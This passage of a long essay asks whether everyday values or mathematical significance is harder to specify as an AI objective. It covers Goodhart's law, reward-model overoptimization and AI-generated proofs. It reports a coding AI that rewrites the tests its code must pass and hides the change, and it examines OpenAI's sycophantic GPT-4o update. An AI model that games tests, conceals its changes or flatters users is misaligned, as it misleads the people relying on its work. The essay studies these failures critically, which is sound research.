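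Later work supports the idea that ordinary text already contains most of what such a function needs. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, took models trained only to predict text and searched, without human labels, for the set of moral labels that was most coherent according to the models. Training on these labels worked at least as well as training on human ones.

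Soares replied that knowing what people value was never the difficulty. As Soares remembers the older arguments, people assumed an AI could learn about human values by reading, and "the hard bit is in making it care". In a later interview with the magazine Persuasion, Soares gave an example from programming. Users report that an AI rewrites the tests its code is supposed to pass, apologises when they object, and then does it again while hiding the change. The AI evidently has the information about what they want but does something else.

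The example shows that a model can have a good account of what people want without acting on it. But it may also be a failure of specification, if developers rewarded the model for passing tests that were a poor proxy for working code. Barnett proposed using the model's account of the target as the objective, which is not what happened here. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* adds that models now acquire concepts such as honesty very early in training. The model therefore already has the concept when developers start shaping its behaviour, though it may not be motivated by it.

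Soares also doubted that Barnett's function would be good enough, arguing that answering moral dilemmas as well as an ordinary person does not identify what is worth optimising for. A powerful optimiser, on this argument, will reach situations that nobody can judge with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. When Barnett asked for something that people could do and future models couldn't, Soares suggested training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. Soares did not expect the model to propose, as later thinkers did, that the machines work out what people would want on reflection, but admitted that this tested the relevant ability only indirectly.

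One commenter thought Barnett and the institute meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant the answers people give when asked, while the institute meant what people would endorse if they knew and thought much more (value extrapolation). The first can be easy to specify while the second remains hard.

The point about caring is important for safety, but it applies equally to mathematical significance. This comparison depends on how accurate the account of each target is and how far it extends beyond familiar cases.

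### Predicting ordinary judgements

The models predict the average person's judgments of familiar cases very accurately. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) uses 555 scenarios that combine 37 behaviours with 15 settings, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. In the study, 555 Americans each rated the appropriateness of 50 scenarios from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5's estimates of the average ratings explained 89% of their variance and came closer to the averages than any participant did. Three later models beat between 96% and 98.7% of participants.

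The participants had a harder task than the model, because they gave their own opinions while the model guessed the average. The published margins of error imply that individual ratings of a typical scenario had a standard deviation of about two points. A person who honestly disagrees with the majority therefore counts as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness is already an estimate of a shared norm. This is plausible for singing in a lift but less so for serious moral questions. Still, the study shows that text alone can teach a model the norms of a society quite precisely.

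*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models' moral verdicts on 500 short cases, with questions such as whether an excuse is reasonable or whether someone deserves what they expect. Three people from a pool of five, all with a similar Central European background, judged each case. The best models matched the majority verdict 88% to 89% of the time, and any two people agreed 88% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a majority is easier to match than one person.

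The human ceiling can be estimated. With three judges and two possible verdicts, all three pairs agree if the verdict is unanimous and one pair in three agrees if it isn't. If *u* is the share of unanimous cases,

u + (1 − u)/3 = 0.88, so u = 0.82.

Each judge was therefore in the majority about 94% of the time (0.82 + 0.18 × 2/3). This slightly overstates agreement, because the judge's own vote helped form the majority. A new judge from the same pool would probably score between 88% and 94%, which puts the models at the bottom of the human range or just below it.

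The models were worse at giving the same reasons as people. In one case, someone who is supposed to pay at a toll booth refuses "because I stole this car". Every person and every model rejected the excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models called it morally wrong. In cases about duties, people cited promise-keeping more than any other principle, and the models cited it much less. However, people also differed a good deal in their reasons. On a scale where 1 means identical, the principles two people chose for everyday wrongs overlapped by 0.42 on average, compared with 0.35 for a person and a model.

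Ratings of AI answers are harder to predict. *DualEval* (2026) reports that a reward model picked the answer people preferred in 74% of 376 general pairs, excluding ties, and in 87.5% of 120 pairs of answers to mathematics questions. The mathematics figure is higher presumably because one answer was often wrong, so it probably reflects correctness more than significance. For long research reports, *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports that an automatic scorer matched human preferences on 65.7% of pairs, while two experts agreed with each other on 71.4%. A scorer that predicts the majority preference can exceed 71.4%, although the paper treats that figure as a practical upper bound. Three experts were unanimous on 57.8% of the pairs, so each was in the majority about 86% of the time on average.

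### Minorities, conflicts and unfamiliar cases

Predicting the average judgment is a poor test of a model when people disagree. Russo and colleagues had models judge 1,618 of the forum's dilemmas many times each, then compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts with the share among people. Models train on this forum, so the researchers had another model rewrite the posts and kept only the 7.2% that it no longer recognised. The GPT models' shares differed from people's by 25 percentage points on average. The models did well where nearly everyone agreed, but were off by about 34 points on the most evenly split dilemmas, often because they gave the same verdict almost every time.

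Some of that gap is unavoidable. The dataset has an average of 32 human judgements per dilemma, and two random groups of 32 people from an evenly divided public would differ by about 10 points by chance. The models' error is more than three times that. The models also drew on a narrower range of values, with ten values making up 81.6% of those they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people. Prompting the models with values that people tend to raise on each topic improved the match by 64.3%, which suggests they had learned more of the variety than they showed by default.

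Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, found the same uniformity in models' choices between courses of action. They took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and wrote options that each served a different value, such as security or tradition. The average profile of ten models correlated at 0.99 with the average of 47 Americans. But every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or more, while pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. A model could therefore match the group's average almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about many of its members. One person's answers are also only partly predictable, since participants who saw the same question twice in a session repeated their answer only 69% of the time.

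The average values that models reproduce may not be those of the whole public. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with a representative sample of American adults and found that most gave too much weight to the concerns typical of liberals and too little to those typical of conservatives. The larger and more capable models differed more from the public. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) found that reward models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly, and that instructing them to take a group's point of view did not fully correct this. Better models won't necessarily remove the bias if it comes from the raters or the developers' choices.

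Conflicts between values cause trouble for written principles as well. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that set two reasonable values against each other. In one, a user with a board meeting in half an hour asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve costs. Being helpful and being honest require different answers. Twelve models gave substantially different answers to more than 70,000 of the requests. The researchers also checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published rules. All five failed the check on 1.1% of a random sample of requests and on 5.1% of the requests where they disagreed strongly, in some cases because the rules contradicted each other. The three models that did the checking agreed on whether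 an answer complied only about 70% of the time.

Models may also fail to act on values they endorse. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, asked models which of ten values should guide their advice in a situation, and then had them write the advice. On a scale where 1 means the advice perfectly matched the chosen values and guessing gives about 0.30, GPT-4o scored 0.45 when it answered directly and 0.42 when it reasoned first. Reasoning also lowered the scores of two of the other three models. Some mismatch is expected, since a short reply can hardly express ten values and another language model did the scoring. People are also inconsistent. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the values people professed correlated at only 0.41 with the ones they chose to act on, compared with 0.32 for models.

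In unusual cases, language models make errors that few people would make. Strimling and colleagues' participants rated waving to a friend in one's own room 7.72 out of 9 on average, but GPT-4.5 predicted 3.02, perhaps because people seldom write about something so ordinary. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Zhang, 2026) reports that adding irrelevant emotional pictures or stories could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even when the case was clear. People's judgements can also depend on irrelevant things, such as background noise, but this sensitivity is worrying in a model that developers might use as an objective.

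### Preferences in place of values

Alignment researchers seldom say what they mean by human values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited work from a starting set of four influential papers and dealt seriously with values. They judged that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, and that 82% used preferences as a substitute. They found that 90% treated values as measurable and 91% did not say whose values they meant. The exceptions include a paper on a model trained on Chinese laws and texts about morality. Only 29 papers stated how many people had supplied ratings, and the number was usually below 100.

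These percentages are rough. The four starting papers are closely tied to learning from human feedback, so papers that cite them were likely to be about preferences. Pairs of readers agreed about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, which is only modestly better than chance because most papers did not define them.

Developers can train a model well without defining the target, as image generators show. But the review shows one way everyday values can look easier to specify than they are. If a developer treats whatever raters prefer as the target, the ratings capture it by definition. Mathematical value would look just as easy to specify if everyone agreed to define significance as the number of citations. The tests of minority views and conflicting values are useful because they show some of what raters' preferences leave out.

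### Which target people demonstrate more

Those who think mathematical value is harder to specify argue that people demonstrate mathematical significance less than everyday values. The number of recorded examples supports this less clearly than one might expect.

| Collection | Size | Rejected options on record |
|---|---|---|
| Main results in Mathlib | 3,205 marked among about 237,000 theorems | Unmarked theorems, all of them good enough to include |
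| Mathematics papers paired by citations | 32,182 pairs | The less cited paper, which was still good enough to circulate |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons | The other answers offered |
| Reddit forum, six months | 684,360 replies to 22,451 posts | Acts that people condemned, with reasons |

Mathematics has tens of thousands of examples, enough to train a useful judge. But the forum has about 30 verdicts on each act, while a theorem in Mathlib usually has only one contributor's decision whether to mark it. With 30 verdicts, a developer can distinguish cases that divide people from cases that everybody finds clear. The forum is also a small part of the evidence about everyday values, because ordinary stories and conversations are full of approval and blame. Textbooks and lectures contain judgments of value about mathematics too, but far fewer people write them.

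Rejected options make a bigger difference. The forum contains many acts that somebody thought defensible but most readers condemned, and its readers explain what was wrong with them. Mathematicians seldom publish failures of this kind. Comparisons of chatbot answers also record rejections, but only of answers that a model happened to produce, and the survey behind Community Alignment shows how much those answers can omit.

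Ordinary people are also qualified to judge most everyday cases. Developers who lack examples of how to decline a wedding invitation can hire a thousand people within a week to write them, but they can't do that for a new definition in ring theory, however much they pay. Exceptions include advice on medicine or inheritance law, where a layperson may prefer a confident wrong answer.

Most new everyday requests also resemble old ones. Quarrels between siblings differ in their details, but what matters in them, such as who promised what and who got hurt, has been familiar for thousands of years. An AI that explores mathematics is supposed to go beyond familiar cases, and the poor predictions for definitions in Mathlib suggest that the examples quickly stop helping when it does.

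These advantages don't always produce more accurate judges. Automatic judges did about as well at picking out the results that authors put in their introductions (67% to 70% of pairs) as at predicting which AI answer people prefer (66% to 74%). The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, and nobody has measured how well mathematicians would do at the first one. But predicting a choice between two respectable options seems difficult for both kinds of value. Everyday values are much easier to judge when right and wrong are plain, as they are in most of ordinary life, so the claim that mathematical value is harder to specify looks correct for familiar choices.

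### Population size and the long future

It looks much weaker for questions about how many people should exist. Suppose one world has 10 billion people with very good lives that each score 100, and another has 2 trillion people with lives barely worth living that each score 1. If the better world is the one with more total welfare, the second is better, with a total of 2 trillion against 1 trillion. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of result the *repugnant conclusion* in 1984, and most people recoil from it. Ranking worlds by average welfare avoids it but has a worse consequence. If everyone alive is in agony and scores −100, adding people in slightly less agony, at −90, raises the average and so counts as an improvement.

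A developer could easily collect a million opinions about which of two possible populations is better. But people find several principles convincing that can't all be true, so more opinions would mainly measure the contradiction more precisely. Nobody has lived in either world, and the people whose existence is in question can't be asked. These cases lack almost everything that makes everyday values easy to learn, including familiar situations, experienced judges and visible failures. Mathematical value is arguably easier to learn than this, because a definition may eventually prove its worth by connecting two subjects, while no comparable event would show that one population size was right.

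The far future raises similar problems, because ratings of single answers can't reveal a fault that exists only in the whole sequence. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, published on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares return to the example of a mind that lacks only boredom and so repeats one excellent day forever. They don't expect this to happen, because engineers skilled enough to load all the other values could almost certainly stop the system before it acted on an incomplete set. Still, a rater who saw one day at a time would approve every one of them.

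So Barnett's evidence is strong for everyday judgements but has little bearing on these questions. A language model can describe the main positions in population ethics because philosophers have written about them at length. But when it predicts the average opinion, its answers contain the same contradictions as that opinion, and a developer still has to decide which of the conflicting principles to give up.

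## What happens when the target is optimised

A program can predict people's choices well and still make a bad objective, because of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart first noticed the problem in monetary policy in 1975.

Tao expects AI to trigger this effect in mathematics for a technical reason and an economic one. Generative models optimise for output that looks satisfactory, which makes them unusually good at meeting a measure without achieving what it is meant to measure. AI companies also have financial reasons to pursue achievements they can quote and benchmark, and mathematicians have long used the same achievements as proxies.

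### Five versions of one goal

Each condition in Tao's rule for solving open problems addresses a failure of the previous version. The simplest version, which is to solve as many problems as possible, produces wrong proofs. Mathematicians with a public email address already regularly receive supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, and AI has increased the number. In February 2026, the First Proof project published ten research-level questions to test AI systems. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis cites the mathematician Daniel Litt's estimate that all the attempts together solved six to eight of them but also produced an enormous amount of garbage. OpenAI did not know which of its own solutions were correct.

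Tao therefore adds that solvers must verify their proofs. But in August 2026 he warned that mathematicians might soon face a verified proof of a major result that no human could explain. Seven weeks later, OpenAI released a proof, with a Lean certificate, of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years and found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She asked another AI model what one component of the proof achieves, and it pieced the answer together from claims scattered through the paper.

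The next version requires clear communication. AI systems write clean sentences, but Tao finds that they often dwell on trivial steps and explain the new ones too briefly. Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* describes one such paper from OpenAI. The paper explains the standard set-up at length but introduces the crucial step, a transformation that aligns all the quantum states, deep in the text as if it were the obvious thing to do. Yuen wished OpenAI had used a couple more prompts to improve the write-up.

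Tao also worries that an AI can polish a proof too much, and better prompts might not prevent this. Human authors leave signs of difficulty, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which show readers where to slow down. When Tao was much younger, he covered a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, but working through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought. If developers rewarded AIs for prose that readers find easy, the AIs could write proofs in which the hard steps look just like the routine ones.

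Even a clear and correct proof may go unused, so the fourth version requires other mathematicians to digest and accept it. The fifth also requires the result to enter the definitive theory of its field. For that, someone has to restate it in its natural generality, replace the first proof with the right one, and connect it to neighbouring results.

A formal proof by the start-up Math Inc shows what can happen without this last stage. Early in 2026, the company produced a Lean version of Maryna Viazovska's theorems on how densely spheres can pack in 8 and 24 dimensions. The proof is correct but is not part of the Mathlib library. According to Bessis, the people who build Mathlib objected strongly to the code because its 200,000 lines offer no intelligible interface for others to build on.

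A machine can count solved problems and check formal proofs. It can only estimate clarity, and acceptance depends on what other people do over several years. Tao says that authors and their tools can't optimise acceptance by themselves. A developer who needs a quick reward signal is therefore likely to train on the second version of the goal, even if they want the fifth.

### Goals that used to rise together

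Mathematicians could leave most of their goals unstated while those goals advanced together. In Tao's example, someone would invent a technique to solve a hard problem. Other researchers would adopt it, teach it to students and write textbooks, and the theory might prove useful elsewhere. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* adds that solving an open problem was the easiest way to verify that work was both new and interesting.

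Bessis's own career shows how this worked. He values two of his definitions in Garside theory, an area of algebra, far above his best-known theorem. The preprint that introduced them never went to a journal, but he used one of the definitions to prove a classical conjecture, and that proof made his reputation. The profession rewarded him for the achievement he values less, which did little harm because he was responsible for both.

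Aougab (2026), in *Navigating the AI Crisis*, leaves open whether the goals were ever correlated. Thurston's theorems about foliations, which drove other people out of the field, show that the correlation was never perfect. The link between hard theorems and new ideas was still real, but it depended on how humans find proofs. A machine that finds proofs differently can break that link, even if nobody optimises very hard.

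Suppose mathematicians solve 100 problems a year, and 80 of the solutions contain a useful new idea. Machines then add 900 solutions, of which 90 contain one. There are now ten times as many solutions and about twice as many ideas, so both goals have advanced. But if people can study only 50 solutions a year and pick them at random, they will find 8 or 9 new ideas a year on average, down from 40. Whether understanding grows or shrinks therefore depends on how well people can choose which solutions to study.

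Solving an open problem produced valuable mathematics in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that the proof used algebraic number theory, which nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Nine mathematicians wrote a companion paper with a streamlined version, and others improved the result within weeks. Four mathematicians then used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture. The proof advanced several of Tao's goals at once, but it had the advantage of settling a famous question, and leading experts studied it immediately.

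### The glut of 2026

Most AI proofs get less attention. Thomas Bloom, one of the four mathematicians, runs a website that collects Erdős's problems. He told Quanta Magazine that people now post papers of 100 to 200 pages after asking an AI to find the proof, check it and write it up, and that "no human has read it, and no human is going to read it". Tao describes dozens of AI submissions to such sites. Many are probably correct, but a substantial number have had no expert volunteer to vouch for them, and some of their submitters say they aren't qualified to do so.

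The label "open" is also a proxy. On Christmas Day 2025, a student posted what he believed was the first fully autonomous AI solution to an Erdős problem that no human had solved. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved it himself in a 1977 paper.

OpenAI's release on 6 October 2026 was much larger. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, it contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of results, and the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If each manuscript took one expert a month to digest, the release would occupy about 60 experts for a year. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a senior mathematician who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor,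 he would have put it "straight into the bin". It also reports that several papers have been withdrawn or changed since the release.

The surge extends across arXiv, the largest server for research preprints. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 9,869 submissions for September 2016, 20,569 for September 2024 and 40,363 for September 2026. Growth averaged about 10% a year over the first eight years and 40% a year over the last two. On 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

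This is weaker evidence for Tao's claim than the unread proofs, because the figures cover every field and a count can't separate good papers from bad ones. The Insider (2026) reports that submissions in artificial intelligence grew more than sixfold in two years, while those in other sections doubled. Moderators are also seeing more thin papers and more projects split into several papers. Authors have good reason to split their work when departments count publications. The cap is also easy to get around, because a joint paper counts only against the person who uploads it, so five co-authors could post ten papers a month.

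### Objectives and incentives

A badly specified objective and a company's commercial interests can both produce unreadable proofs, but they need different remedies. Work done outside companies helps separate the two causes. Bloom was surprised that, until spring 2026, most of the new AI results on Erdős problems came from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models. They had no investors to impress, yet some of them posted proofs they could not check. A system that produces proofs and a culture that gives credit for solutions are enough to cause the problem.

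Other harms would remain even if the objective were perfect, because a better measure of significance wouldn't stop companies from racing each other or make them publish their results. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes mathematics as an unusual form of marketing for AI companies. OpenAI says it turned its model on the Millennium Prize Problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. In late October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underpins particle physics, rests on sound mathematics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that the company withheld all 1,147 pages while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with them.

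Bessis thinks mathematicians are partly to blame. Under their "honor code", the best jobs go to whoever proves the hardest theorems, and people who explain or tidy up get almost nothing. After Math Inc announced its formal proof, little credit was left for anyone who turned it into usable library code. Tao recommends putting less emphasis on being first to solve a problem and more on exposition, refereeing and the other work of digesting results. A developer who rewards an AI for each open problem it solves is copying a proxy that the profession already used to reward people.

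The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, objected more broadly to the October release. The Indian Express' *'Mathematicians did not ask for this'* quotes its complaint that nobody had requested the work. Aaronson replied that open problems are there for anyone to solve, and imagined Hardy asking Ramanujan who had ordered his bizarre identities. Whether anyone requested a result is a poor guide to its significance, since much of the best mathematics answered questions that nobody had asked.

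### A chatbot trained to please

A well-documented case of the same failure involves everyday values. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users found that it flattered them, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this, combined with other changes, had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

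A thumbs-up usually means that an answer was good, so it is a useful signal when it has a modest weight in the reward. Suppose an honest answer to someone with a poor business plan scores 8 for quality and 5 for approval, and a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If approval makes up a fifth of the reward and quality the rest, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If approval makes up half, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5. The flattering answer wins whenever approval makes up more than a third of the reward.

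OpenAI's checks missed the problem. The new version did well on automatic evaluations, and users in a trial seemed to like it, as one would expect of a model trained to win their approval. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI based its release decision on tests that did not measure sycophancy.

Commercial incentives also encourage flattery, because a company gains when pleased users come back. But the faulty reward could have caused the flattery without them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that people rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and trusted the model more. A charity that trained a model on such ratings would also risk making it sycophantic.

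Researchers have measured how this kind of failure grows. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton let one large reward model stand in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its verdicts. They then optimised answers against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. When they simply picked the highest-scoring of *n* answers, the large model's score followed the curve

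R(d) = d(α − βd),

where *d* measures how far the selection has moved the system from its original behaviour, and α and β are constants that depend on the smaller reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance all the gains are gone.

For this method, d² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If the peak came at the best of 100 answers, *d* would be 1.9. The gains would vanish at *d* = 3.8, which takes about 5 million answers. Picking the best answer is therefore a fairly gentle form of optimisation, and training can move a system much further. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found similar declines in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Quality often began to fall before the system had gone through the training data once.

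Nobody has drawn such a curve for mathematical significance, partly because there is no trusted judge to serve as the large model. The nearest evidence is Gangloff's test on machine-written variants, in which the learned profile usually scored a narrower version of a theorem higher than the original. An AI that optimised for that profile could raise its score by replacing good theorems with narrower ones that are still true.

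### What a proof checker holds fixed

Mathematics has one protection that the chatbot lacked. A developer can withhold all reward until a proof checker accepts the AI's proof, and only then score the theorem's significance. A false theorem earns nothing, however heavily the developer weights elegance or novelty. In the business-plan example, approval could outweigh quality because the reward added them together. Some everyday answers have parts that a program can check, such as a sum or a date, but no program can certify that a plan deserves praise.

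The checker verifies a proof only against the formal statement it is given, and that statement may not mean what people think it means. In October 2026, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that OpenAI's Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes problem does not match the accompanying paper. According to Hindustan Times, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, a public log of AI attempts at Erdős problems, has a category called "technicality" for answers that address the statement as written but not the intended problem. Bloom often had to work out what Erdős must have meant before anyone could formalise a problem. People therefore still have to compare the formal statement with the question they care about, although this takes far less work than reading the whole proof.

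A checker also becomes less useful for finding significant results as AI gets better at proving things. Suppose a share *p* of a system's proofs are correct, and a share *s* of the correct results are worth having. Without a checker, the share of its output that is both correct and worth having is *ps*. A checker removes the incorrect proofs, which raises that share to *s*, an increase by a factor of 1/*p*. If the system is right once in 20 attempts, the checker makes good results 20 times as common in what people read, but if it is right 95% of the time, they become only about 5% more common. In either case, if only one correct result in a hundred is worth having, the same is true of the results that pass the checker.

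Those 99 are harder to reject than wrong proofs. An editor can reject a wrong proof at the first serious error, but rejecting a certified one means arguing that a true theorem isn't worth publishing. Mathlib's community faced this problem with Math Inc's code. It could not say the proof was wrong, and Bessis notes that outsiders could easily mistake its objections for hostility to technology.

The certificate helps much more when people already care about the statement. Mathematicians knew the Navier–Stokes proof was worth trying to understand because it came with a certificate. Sometimes the answer is valuable even if nobody understands the proof. Bessis thinks it would be rational to spend $10 billion of computing on the equations of plasma containment if this brought fusion power sooner, but he would not say the same of the Riemann hypothesis.

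*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) is a benchmark that separates choosing worthwhile problems from checking solutions. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 open problems on his site for their interest and difficulty, and Lean checks whether an AI has solved them. An AI can't raise its score by proving something dull, because a mathematician has already chosen the statements. This leaves much less room for error, but only for questions that people have already asked.

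Windows on Theory predicts that new abstractions will let people keep up with AI without following every step of a proof, just as nobody checks by hand that a computer has multiplied two large numbers correctly. Tao suggests that authors should not publish a result until they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, even if they have a formal proof. This rule would let editors reject a lot of mathematics that is formally proved but worthless. It would also have kept OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture out of the journals until somebody could explain it.

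## What mistakes cost, and how soon they show

The unread proofs of 2026 wasted a lot of experts' time, but nobody lost their health or their savings because of them. Gwern's case for treating mathematics as easy depends on this, since someone who can make many mistakes without serious harm doesn't need to write a good objective at the first attempt. But this only helps if the mistakes do little harm and somebody notices them early enough to learn from them.

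### Christiano's low-stakes setting

In *low stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano precisely defined when mistakes do little harm. He calls a situation *low-stakes* if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only the system's average behavior matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. The definition also requires that no AI can quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people, because retraining would then come too late.

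In a low-stakes setting, a good objective is much of what a system needs to be safe. Developers usually also worry that a system trained on a good objective may behave badly in a situation that its training didn't include. Here they can let it act in the new situation, score what it does and train it on the result. By assumption, its mistakes in the meantime do little harm. Retraining can't fix a bad objective, because it only makes the system better at the wrong thing.

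Christiano's formal goal compares the system with an aligned one that makes the same series of decisions. The total loss should be at most a constant times

ρ × k × √T,

where T is the number of decisions, ρ is the most that a single decision can cost, and k is the number of decisions that pass before the system can learn from one. The average loss per decision is then ρk/√T, leaving out the constant. Suppose a bad decision costs one referee-day and k is 100. After 10,000 decisions the bound allows a loss of a full referee-day on each, which is no guarantee at all. After a million it allows a tenth of a day. If k is 1,000, reaching a tenth of a day takes 100 million decisions, so a delay ten times as long requires a hundred times as many decisions. The argument for the bound is rigorous only for simpler learning problems than training a neural network, but Christiano expects something similar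 to hold in practice.

A late verdict has the same effect as a large k, because nobody can train on a verdict that doesn't exist yet. Christiano accepts that some feedback takes years, and would settle for a system that does as well as an aligned one according to the best expectations available at the time. In mathematics, this means scoring a new theory by how promising it looks now, which requires a good judge of unfinished work. So even if mistakes do little harm, the difficulty of specifying mathematical significance remains unless verdicts also come quickly.

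### Ninety years from Lasker to Wiles

In the example that cohenmacaulay used against Gwern, a mistake could go unnoticed for a very long time. Around 1637, Pierre de Fermat wrote in the margin of a book that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2, and that the margin was too small for his proof. cohenmacaulay imagines people finding the note after Fermat's death and setting advanced AI systems to recover the proof. Most of the systems try factoring tricks and rearranged equations, the number theory of the day. One drifts away from these methods and fills pages with "primary decomposition" and "Krull dimension", while another writes about cohesive rings and quasitowers. The overseers have to decide which of them to reward.

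The first system's ideas are real and belong to the theory of ideals. In 1847 Gabriel Lamé announced a proof of Fermat's claim that split xⁿ + yⁿ into factors in a larger number system. He assumed that numbers in such systems factor in only one way, as whole numbers do, but often they don't. Among the numbers a + b√−5, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four factors splits any further. Ernst Kummer had already found a failure of this kind in one of Lamé's systems. He solved much of the problem with "ideal numbers", which let him prove Fermat's claim for many exponents. Richard Dedekind later replaced these with *ideals*, sets of numbers that serve as the missing factors.

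Primary decomposition breaks up ideals in much more general rings, roughly as 12 breaks up into 4 × 3. Krull dimension counts the steps in the longest chain of prime ideals, each inside the next. For polynomials in two variables with real coefficients, it is 2, the same as the dimension of a plane. Neither definition involves sums of powers.

cohenmacaulay says that primary decomposition came more or less directly from failed proofs of Fermat's claim, but the history is less tidy. Emanuel Lasker, who was also the world chess champion, proved the theorem for polynomials in 1905, and his questions came largely from the geometry of polynomial equations. Emmy Noether extended it to a far wider class of rings in 1921, and Wolfgang Krull developed the theory of dimension over the next two decades. Andrew Wiles published his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, 90 years after Lasker's paper.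 To close its last gap, Wiles and Richard Taylor showed that certain rings are "complete intersections", a property that mathematicians define with the help of dimension.

An overseer who rewarded visible progress towards Fermat's Last Theorem would probably have counted the exponents for which it had been proved. That number rose for well over a century. By 1993, researchers had used computers to prove the theorem for exponents up to four million, but their methods, which descended from Kummer's, never produced a proof for every exponent. Lasker's paper settled no exponents, and a treatise on quasitowers wouldn't have either, so the two would have earned the same reward. Wiles proved the theorem by proving part of a conjecture about elliptic curves that dates from the 1950s. The conjecture's connection with Fermat's equation became clear only in the 1980s, so no number theorist in 1960 could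 have told the overseer that it would lead to the proof.

The example is weaker if the overseer has broader interests. Algebraists and geometers began using Noether's ideas within about a decade, long before anyone needed them for Fermat. Gwern's test is whether new theorems shorten proofs of theorems people care about. Her work would have done well on it quite early if the list of those theorems had been long enough. So how soon a new theory's value shows depends on how many problems the overseer checks it against. Some useful theories would still show their value late, and it's impossible to know in advance which ones.

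Machines may also shorten the wait. Gwern suggested giving many AI systems random axioms, a distant theorem to reach and a fixed time to search, then keeping the systems that succeed and repeating the process with variations. The surviving systems might learn which detours tend to prove useful from thousands of short searches, rather than from the one long history of mathematics. The weakness is that this method selects only for detours that prove useful within the time limit. Nobody knows whether systems trained this way would have favoured Lasker's work.

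Speed helps less when people have to judge the result. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, two independent groups confirmed it the next day. But Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the proof was too long and too rough for anyone to say yet whether its ideas will help in other areas, and predicts that mathematicians will spend months studying it.

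Discarding work can also be a mistake, and it leaves very little evidence. If overseers punish an AI for inventing primary decomposition, nobody sees the proofs that would have used it, and retraining teaches the AI to avoid that whole line of research. The lost electricity that Gwern mentioned is a fair measure of the harm from a bad theorem, but it understates the harm from discarding a good theory.

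### Everyday mistakes

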